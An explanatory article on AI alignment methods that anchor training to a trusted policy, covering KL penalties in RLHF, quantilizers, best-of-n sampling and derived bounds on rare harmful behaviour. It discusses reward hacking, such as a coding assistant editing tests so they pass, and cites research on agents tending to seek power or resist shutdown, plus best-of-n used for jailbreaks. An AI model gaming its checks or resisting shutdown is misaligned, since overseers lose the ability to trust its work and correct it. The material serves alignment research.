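# What AI alignment loses when training is no longer anchored to a trusted policy

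## Anchored training and what it is meant to protect

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. One family of methods starts from behaviour that people already trust and limits how far a new system may depart from it. An anchor is any part of a training or decision rule that sets such a limit. The best-known anchor for language models is a penalty that grows as the model under training drifts from an earlier copy of itself. Since 2024 several widely used training methods have dropped this penalty, which raises the question of what it was protecting.

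A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the trained network, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Treating a whole response as one action is often simpler.

### From predicting text to pursuing a reward

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the network adjusts its parameters to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

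*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the later stages of training for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement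 learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

When a task has checkable answers, a program such as a unit test for code or an answer checker for mathematics can replace the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning.

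In RLHF, the SFT model usually also serves as the reference policy, the fixed policy that training stays close to. Papers also call it the base policy or the prior. It differs from the trusted policy, which is the behaviour that people rely on to be safe, such as that of a careful human professional. An SFT model imitates demonstrations on thousands of prompts, and on all other prompts it extrapolates from those demonstrations and from internet text.

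### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes two rewards in its formal set-up: the proxy reward, which is the score that training optimizes, and the true reward, which is a function that the designers want to maximize but cannot access.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early case in language models, in which GPT-2 was trained to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Copying is an easy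 way to be accurate, and a labeler who mainly checks for copied text can work fast. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but fails the true goal. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

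### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: take the responses that the trained policy gives, look at how much likelier each is than under the reference, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

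Take a coding assistant with a failing test and two possible actions, to repair the program or to edit the test so that it passes. The reference policy repairs with probability 0.9 and edits the test with probability 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Then

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

A policy that always edits the test has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from this reference. If the reference edited tests only once in a million times, the divergence would be 13.8 nats, and if it never edited them, the divergence would be infinite. The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. From the reference to the trained policy, it is 0.368 nats in the 50–50 case. Training penalties nearly always run from the trained policy to the reference. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from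 Human Feedback* that this makes the penalty large where the new model puts substantial probability on text that was unlikely under the reference.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

The standard objective is the expected proxy reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

with x the prompt, y a response drawn from π, r the reward and β a positive number that sets the price of distance.

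*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler's team had already trained GPT-2 to produce positive sentiment without the penalty, and the model answered different prompts with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The sentiment classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. A bonus for variety alone produced more varied gibberish with the same average score, so the model needed a pull towards natural language in particular.

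A short derivation gives the exact optimum. Fix a prompt and write the objective as a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The quantity in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

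π_opt(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose the proxy reward scores the edited test one point above the repair. The coding assistant's optimal policy then depends on β as follows:

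| β | Probability of editing the test | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.455 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

If the reference policy already produces a hack one time in ten, the penalty only slows the hack's growth. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (the kind of network behind many image generators), shows that the odds between two outputs under the optimal policy equal their odds under the reference times exp of the reward difference over β. When the reference is equally likely to produce a good output and a bad one, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more likely. This helps explain why copied summaries became more common in the training run by Ziegler's team despite a KL penalty. The untrained model already copied some of the time, so the penalty did little to prevent more copying.

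The same β also has different effects on different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates that bringing a model to 90% correct answers on a pass-or-fail task takes β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

The derivation also assumes that training applies the penalty exactly, which real code may not do. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the corrective pull of different implementations. In the exact version, the pull on a response grows with ln(π/π₀). GRPO, a popular variant of PPO, uses 1 − π₀/π, which can never exceed 1. When a response is a thousand times more likely than under the reference, the exact pull is 6.9 and GRPO's is 0.999, so two training runs with the same β can have quite different anchors.

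### The reference as a prior

The formula for π_opt has the form of Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it should be read that way. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimum is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

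Without the penalty, reward maximization puts all probability on the top-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues base their case on this result and stress that it doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Even if the reward were perfect and one response really were the best, nobody would want a language model that could produce only that response. They also point to methods outside reinforcement learning that aim at a similar target distribution and do about as well. From this they infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

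The Bayesian reading distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. It also shows that anchoring relies on both a good prior and good evidence. A flawed proxy reward is misleading evidence, and a small β gives it heavy weight. Korbak and colleagues concede that reward models are imperfect proxies open to exploitation, and that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

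### What is left as β goes to zero

As β shrinks, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. If a single response has the top score, it ends up with all the probability. On pass-or-fail tasks, many responses tie for the top score, and Dymetman proves that the optimal policy then approaches the reference policy filtered to correct responses. Wrong responses fall to zero probability, while correct ones keep the same proportions relative to each other. In a five-response example, the reference gives the three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. In the limit these become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the reference.

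So even a tiny penalty breaks ties between policies that earn the same reward. When β is exactly 0, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the same score, including one that gives the same correct answer every time.

In practice the tie-breaker may fail before β reaches zero, because a real network may be unable to represent the filtered policy. Dymetman illustrates this with a model too simple to match the filtered distribution. The model generates three-token sequences, and 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The best policy found in training put 97% of its probability on three sequences at β = 0.2, and on just one at β = 0.1, although the same model class contained policies much closer to the filtered reference. Dymetman offers this collapse as a qualitative prediction for large models, not a theorem.

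The filtered reference is not always worth keeping, either. A faulty checker accepts some hacks along with honest solutions, and filtering preserves the reference's mix of the two. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had pushed hacks below their share in that mix, but raising β to 0.3 erased the improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

Without a penalty, the reference is only the starting point for training, but the starting point still matters. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert reports evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original policy, even when the objective includes no term favoring them.

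### Four kinds of anchor

The KL penalty is one of several anchors that measure distance from a policy held fixed throughout training.

Other anchors leave a trusted distribution unchanged and alter only how a system selects samples from it. The simplest is filtering, in which the system draws responses until one is acceptable. With a yes-or-no criterion, filtering yields the same distribution that the KL-penalized optimum approaches as β goes to zero, and it needs no training. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, which is less drastic than always taking the best-scoring option.

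A trust region limits how far one training step can move the policy from the policy just before it. PPO does this by clipping the change in each token's probability. Because the comparison point moves with the policy, many small steps can still add up to a large change. Ziegler's team used PPO throughout, and its step limits did not stop the unpenalized model from producing gibberish.

The remaining group of methods limits effects on the world. An impact regularizer penalizes changes to the world, or to the options available in it, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. Impact is different from distance between policies, because a one-line command that deletes a database may be fairly probable under the reference policy and still do enormous damage.

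### What an anchor might protect

People most often hope that anchoring will cap rare bad behaviour. If the reference almost never does something terrible, a policy close to it should almost never do so either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, so hacking is sure to stay rare only if it is rare in the reference and the divergence is small. The second condition is strict. Ziegler's team allowed a KL budget (the total divergence over a whole response) of 10 nats for sentiment, which is enough to turn something the reference writes once in 22,000 responses into something the trained policy writes every time.

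A more modest aim is to keep the policy's responses within the range where the reward model is accurate. A reward model learns from responses that earlier policies wrote, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. It is an empirical question whether staying close to the reference policy keeps the proxy reward close to the true reward.

An anchor might also preserve norms that nobody wrote into the reward. Ziegler's team relied on this openly, asking labelers to judge only style and leaving coherence and staying on topic to the KL term. A coding error then showed how much the norms preserved depend on the reference. The error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt. The reference kept the text fluent but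 did not prevent the explicit content, and the researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Another hope is that anchored training will limit side effects. Careful people rarely cause serious damage while pursuing a goal, so a system that acts much as they do should rarely cause it either, provided that similar actions lead to similar outcomes.

Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and overseers need to be able to read this reasoning to check it for signs of trouble. A reference model trained on human text tends to reason in words that people can follow. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong. We don't yet know whether anchoring training to the reference model prevents these problems. Whether readable reasoning is also honest is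 a separate open question.

Finally, KL divergence can measure how far training has moved a model from its reference policy. Ziegler's team adjusted β during a run to hold the divergence at a chosen value, so that they could compare runs fairly. According to Lambert, a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He also cites a study in which divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, closely tracked how much the model had forgotten of its old tasks (R² = 0.96). That study measured KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, the reverse of the direction used in the usual penalty. Measuring divergence requires a reference policy but not a penalty. The lecture includes the log of a run at β = 0 in which the divergence was still displayed while the reward climbed.

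## Quantilizers and the limit they place on harm

A quantilizer uses the proxy reward only to choose among actions drawn from a trusted distribution, unlike training with a KL penalty. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Designers who use a quantilizer give up some of the highest scores in exchange for an upper limit on expected harm, which holds even if they cannot say which actions are harmful.

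### Mild optimization

An agent that maximizes its proxy reward takes the highest-scoring action it can find, however strange. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well without searching for the most extreme way to score highly.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, is an older idea of this kind. A satisficing agent sets a threshold and accepts any option that clears it. This rules out weak options but not strange ones. The agent might even build a maximizer to do its work, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. Taylor kept the idea of a good-enough action but had the agent draw it from a distribution of ordinary actions.

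### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as what careful professionals do when given the task. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fraction q of D's total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth of what the trusted professionals would do. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches always picking the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under D.

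Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the quantilizer's probabilities as

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off,

Q(a) = 0 for actions below it,

with whatever probability remains going to the action at the cut-off. It follows that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under D. This is plain for actions above and below the cut-off. The action at the cut-off and those above it have a combined probability of at least q under D, so dividing all their probabilities by q would give a total of at least 1. The remainder left for the cut-off action is therefore at most D(a)/q.

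Now let C(a) be a hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. As long as C is never negative,

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · C(a) / q = E_D[C] / q.

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if no one knows the cost C.

Suppose careful system administrators destroy data worth $1 million once in every 100,000 routine tasks, for an average cost of $10 per task. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses among the actions these administrators take will destroy the data at most once in 1,000 tasks, for an average cost of at most $1,000 per task. It reaches that limit only if every destructive action scores in the top 1%. If destructive actions score no better than others, the rate stays at one in 100,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because it takes the destructive action every time if that action scores highest.

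The bound also gives a way to set q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, suggests starting from the acceptable error, r. If the trusted distribution's average error is at most c, then q is set to c/r. In the example, where c is $10, an operator who can tolerate $200 per task would choose q = 10/200, or 0.05.

### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

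Taylor also proved that no rule with the same worst-case expected cost earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer. For any other rule for choosing actions, let 1/q be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability over D. If all the hidden cost falls on that action, the rule's expected cost is 1/q times that of D, so its worst case is no better than that of a q-quantilizer. The quantilizer also earns at least as much proxy reward, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as a cap of 1/q allows before it moves down the ranking. A rule that sometimes takes actions D never takes has no limit on its expected cost.

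Carey points out that this affects some common compromises between imitating people and maximizing a score. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has probability zero under D. An algorithm that outputs the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and human-likeness then has no guaranteed minimum performance, because the guarantee requires choosing actions with some randomness.

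The KL-penalized optimum keeps some randomness. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, places it and the quantilizer in one family. An agent that trades its score against KL divergence arrives at the exponential weighting derived in the previous section. If the penalty is on the logarithm of the largest probability ratio instead, the agent becomes a quantilizer. A KL budget limits an average, so it can let the probability of a single rare action grow by a much larger factor than a limit on the largest ratio would.

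The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't say which q works best on a given problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example that helps here. A model has three possible responses. A good one has probability 0.49, true quality 0.9 and proxy reward 0.62. A mediocre one also has probability 0.49, with true quality 0.6 and proxy reward 0.48. A rare hack has probability 0.02, true quality 0.4 and the highest proxy reward, 0.64. Quantilizers would do as follows:

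| q | Probability of the hack | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets nearly all the benefit, because it discards the mediocre response. Below about q = 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than plain imitation. The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, so an operator who watches only that reward can't tell when to stop.

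The safe degree of selection depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

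### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The cost bound assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey's "robust reward problem" drops this assumption. The true reward is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent knows the proxy, has demonstrations of the task, and knows that the hidden reward averages at least −k over those demonstrations. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it by example. A strategy's value is the lowest true reward it could earn under any hidden reward consistent with what the agent knows.

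If the hidden reward of any action can be at most c, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its expected true reward is at least

E_Q[proxy reward] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

With c = 0 this is Taylor's bound. The last term matters when ordinary behaviour does unrecorded good. Suppose half of all administrators make a backup before they start, half don't, and skipping the backup is faster. Making a backup has a hidden reward of c and skipping it has a hidden reward of −c, so the demonstrations' hidden reward averages zero and k = 0. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks by speed always skips the backup and loses c, exactly the loss the formula allows. Doubling the demonstrations' average hidden cost would give a loss of zero.

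The result changes if hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not. Quantilizing then never guarantees more than the better of maximizing and imitating. Suppose the best available proxy score is 100, the demonstrations average 60, and k = 5. Imitation guarantees 55. If no hidden loss can exceed 20, maximizing guarantees 80, while a 0.1-quantilizer whose actions average 95 guarantees 75. If hidden losses can reach 1,000, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −900 and the quantilizer's to −905, so imitation's 55 is the best guarantee.

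If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. A huge hidden loss on the first and an offsetting gain on the second can leave the demonstrators' average unchanged while ruining the strategy.

For a narrow task, designers may be able to argue that no ordinary action does a great deal of good that the proxy doesn't record. For open-ended work with long-run consequences, any such limit is hard to defend, so Taylor's guarantee is weak or absent. Carey notes that a quantilizer may still do well in such cases if the proxy is close to the true goal, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

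### Three tests in simulated environments

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments whose proxy rewards can be gamed. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. A reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must travel without falling, and the proxy is its average forward lean, which correlates with good performance when people control the robot. The learner leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, but the designers object to trapping the ball between two bumpers. The learner trapped the ball and kept it there.

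To build the quantilizers, Carey sorted human-played episodes by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He had 901 episodes for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three environments. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat a network that imitated all the episodes, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the reinforcement learners are the only baseline that the quantilizers beat in all three environments.

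Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, contrary to what the theory would have predicted. The theory's guarantee covered only Video Pinball, the one environment where the hidden reward had an upper limit. Carey suggests that errors arose because the quantilizers learned from a sample of human play instead of the full distribution, and because they only approximated the behaviour in the top fraction. The small amount of data may also have contributed, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

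### Corrupted rewards

A related result needs no human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Without assumptions about the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This is because every environment has a counterpart in which good and bad states are swapped but all the readings are the same, so no agent can tell the two apart.

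Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the states truly have a reward of δ or more. If a fraction p of the states are corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most p/(1 − δ). The average true reward is then at least

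δ · (1 − p/(1 − δ)).

This is largest at δ = 1 − √p, where it equals (1 − √p)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret per step is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learner can have regret close to 1.

Everitt and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Good tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and ordinary tiles 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps. It includes Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and a softmax version that chooses more randomly.

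| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers did far better on average, but results varied widely between runs because an agent that drew the corrupt tile stayed on it. With only one good tile, an agent equally likely to draw that tile or the corrupt one should earn about 0.45 on average, and the strictest quantilizer earned much less.

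This version draws from a uniform distribution over states, so its safety depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones. Safety also depends on what the agent samples. If many routes lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks at random among high-scoring policies will mostly pick policies that reach that state. The researchers define a more general agent that spreads its choices over policies that collect reward in different places, but they call it unsuitable for practical use.

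### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simple relative of the quantilizer for language models. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. Meta used the method in training Llama 2, and it is a common way to use extra computation on a hard question.

In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples n corresponds to a quantilizer's 1/q. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with at most n times its probability under the reference. So no response becomes more than n times as likely, and the expected hidden harm is at most n times what it is under the reference.

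For the same cap, a true quantilizer gets more proxy reward than best-of-n, as the optimality theorem requires. When ties are rare, the best of 10 samples outscores a fresh draw from the reference 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer does so 95% of the time. Best-of-n does worse because all ten draws are sometimes poor, but it doesn't require estimating where the top tenth begins.

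Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n selects the better output almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without bound. The formula is accurate when every possible response is so improbable that the n draws rarely include duplicates, as is often true of long texts.

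By this formula, the best of 16 responses is at most 1.84 nats from the reference, and the best of 1,000 is at most 5.9. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler's team allowed for sentiment would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. A variant of best-of-n can approximate the KL-penalized optimum without any training. It picks one of the n samples at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the variant's divergence from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

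A cap on added harm does not ensure that selection does any good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation that selected the sample with the highest proxy score out of n, with n as high as 65,536, where the proxy was the sum of the true value and an independent error. The true value of the selected sample kept rising with n when the error followed a bell curve, but never rose significantly above zero when the error had extremely heavy tails, because the selected sample was then the one with the largest error.

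### Repeated decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice, and it compounds over a sequence of choices. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, each step can become ten times more likely, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become 10¹⁰ times more likely. A scheme that careful people would carry through once in ten billion attempts could become a near certainty. The limit is even weaker for a language model that quantilizes each token separately. Even with q = 0.9, a particular response of 1,000 tokens can become more than 10⁴⁵ times more likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges.

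An agent can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing once, over whole plans or responses. The factor then stays at 1/q, but the agent gets only one round of selection for the entire task.

The alternative is to assume more about the harm. If each round of a repeated game has a hidden cost that depends only on that round's action, the total expected cost stays within 1/q times the trusted policy's total, however many rounds there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, another Alignment Forum post, extends this idea to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of environments where actions change the state. The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty in the reward function, and the post gives an algorithm that finds the best quantilizing policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption suits harm that each step does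 by itself, but it fits poorly when harm comes from a combination of steps that the model's state does not record, such as noting a password on Monday and using it on Friday.

### A small q is a strong search

An agent needs to look through about a million samples to find an action in the top millionth of a distribution D (q = 10⁻⁶). Identifying that sample takes about 20 bits, since log₂(1/q) ≈ 20. An optimizer whose only limit is an output of about 20 bits could therefore match the quantilizer by naming the same sample. The reverse also holds if strategies are computer programs and D favours short ones. The best 20-bit program then has a probability of very roughly one in a million, so a quantilizer with q near that value will do as well. By this argument, anyone who fears a superintelligent optimizer with a 20-bit output should also fear a quantilizer with q at one in a million.

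The equivalence covers only the proxy reward, and half of it depends on D being a distribution over arbitrary programs. If D describes careful human behaviour, 20 bits of selection pick one of a million things that careful people might do, which is much safer than choosing among arbitrary programs. Some of those actions may still be bad, and a strong search can find them. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n sampling as an effective way to jailbreak models, or get past their safety training. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer applies only 6.6 bits of selection.

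Operators will be tempted to lower q. *Embedded Agency* describes the acceptable risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance as the operator turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

### Power-seeking

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that mild optimization alone does not ensure that an agent has less reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, which is one of the hopes for it. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Four of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes make survival the best choice, because two of the outcomes require staying alive. The paper's theorem covers maximizers, satisficers, quantilizers and agents that take the best of several random options. If staying alive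 offers n times as many outcomes as dying, then at least n times as many versions of any given utility function favour staying alive as oppose it.

For quantilizers, however, the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over outcomes. An agent that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random also survives two times out of three, so the tendency is already present in the uniform distribution, though it need not be present in a trusted one. If careful people would take a certain power-seeking action once in 1,000 tries, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100, whatever its utility function. This protection depends on how the trusted people behave. If they routinely ask for larger budgets and wider access, the quantilizer may do so up to ten times as often.

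### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Nobody can write out the distribution of careful human behaviour by hand, so the natural substitute is a model trained on examples of it. The bound on harm is then relative to what the model does, which may differ from what the people would do. The distribution must also have some variety, because a very accurate predictor of one person may give almost all its probability to a single action, leaving a quantilizer little to choose from.

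*Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of estimating the average error. When harms are rare, this takes many tasks. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 tasks, an operator needs to observe about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

A quantilizer's abilities are also limited by the distribution it samples from. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person would, so it usually gets them wrong when it imitates human solvers. A quantilizer built on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless q is so small that the guarantee is weak. MIRI also notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

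MIRI suggests that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, can avoid building a maximizer to do its task, since it would be bizarre for a person to do this and the action would have low probability under D. *Embedded Agency* is less hopeful and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true. A quantilizer avoids building maximizers only to the extent that the trusted people avoid it, and people at a software company routinely start optimization programs.

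### Without a distribution to sample from

Without a trusted distribution, a quantilizer has no "top tenth" to sample from, and there is no baseline for measuring added harm. A uniform distribution over actions is a poor replacement because there is no reason to trust random actions, such as random commands run on a computer. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues works with uniform sampling only because it assumes many good states and few corrupt ones.

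A developer could instead apply best-of-n sampling to the policy that training has produced. No response would become more than n times likelier than under that policy, but the policy may already have drifted from the original model. If training has made a harmful response 1,000 times likelier than it was in the original model, taking the best of 16 can make it 16,000 times likelier, and the guarantee covers only the factor of 16.

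## KL penalties and the decline of true reward

Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty limits only how far the policy diverges from the reference on average, so it offers weak protection against rare disasters. The case for it depends more on the hope that a policy close to the reference stays where the proxy reward is accurate.

### What a KL budget guarantees for rare behaviour

Take any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, such as deleting a user's files. Suppose the reference policy shows it with probability e and the trained policy with probability p. Sorting responses into these two groups discards detail, which can only lower the KL divergence. A policy with a KL budget of K must therefore satisfy

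p · ln(p/e) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≤ K.

On the left, p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) is never less than −ln 2, and −(1 − p) · ln(1 − e) is never negative. It follows that

p · ln(1/e) ≤ K + ln 2.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives this bound along with sharper versions. The simple form is loose for small budgets. For a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million responses, it allows p = 5% even when K = 0, where the two policies are identical. The table below is instead calculated from the full inequality, for the same behaviour. The last column is for a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q is ln(1/q) nats from its reference, so at 10 nats q is about 1/22,000.

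| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability under the KL budget | Highest probability for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

With a KL budget of 1 nat, a policy can make the behaviour about 95,000 times likelier. This is possible because the natural logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and that amount enters the KL average for only the 9.5% of responses that show the behaviour. A quantilizer with the same divergence can make the behaviour at most 2.7 times likelier.

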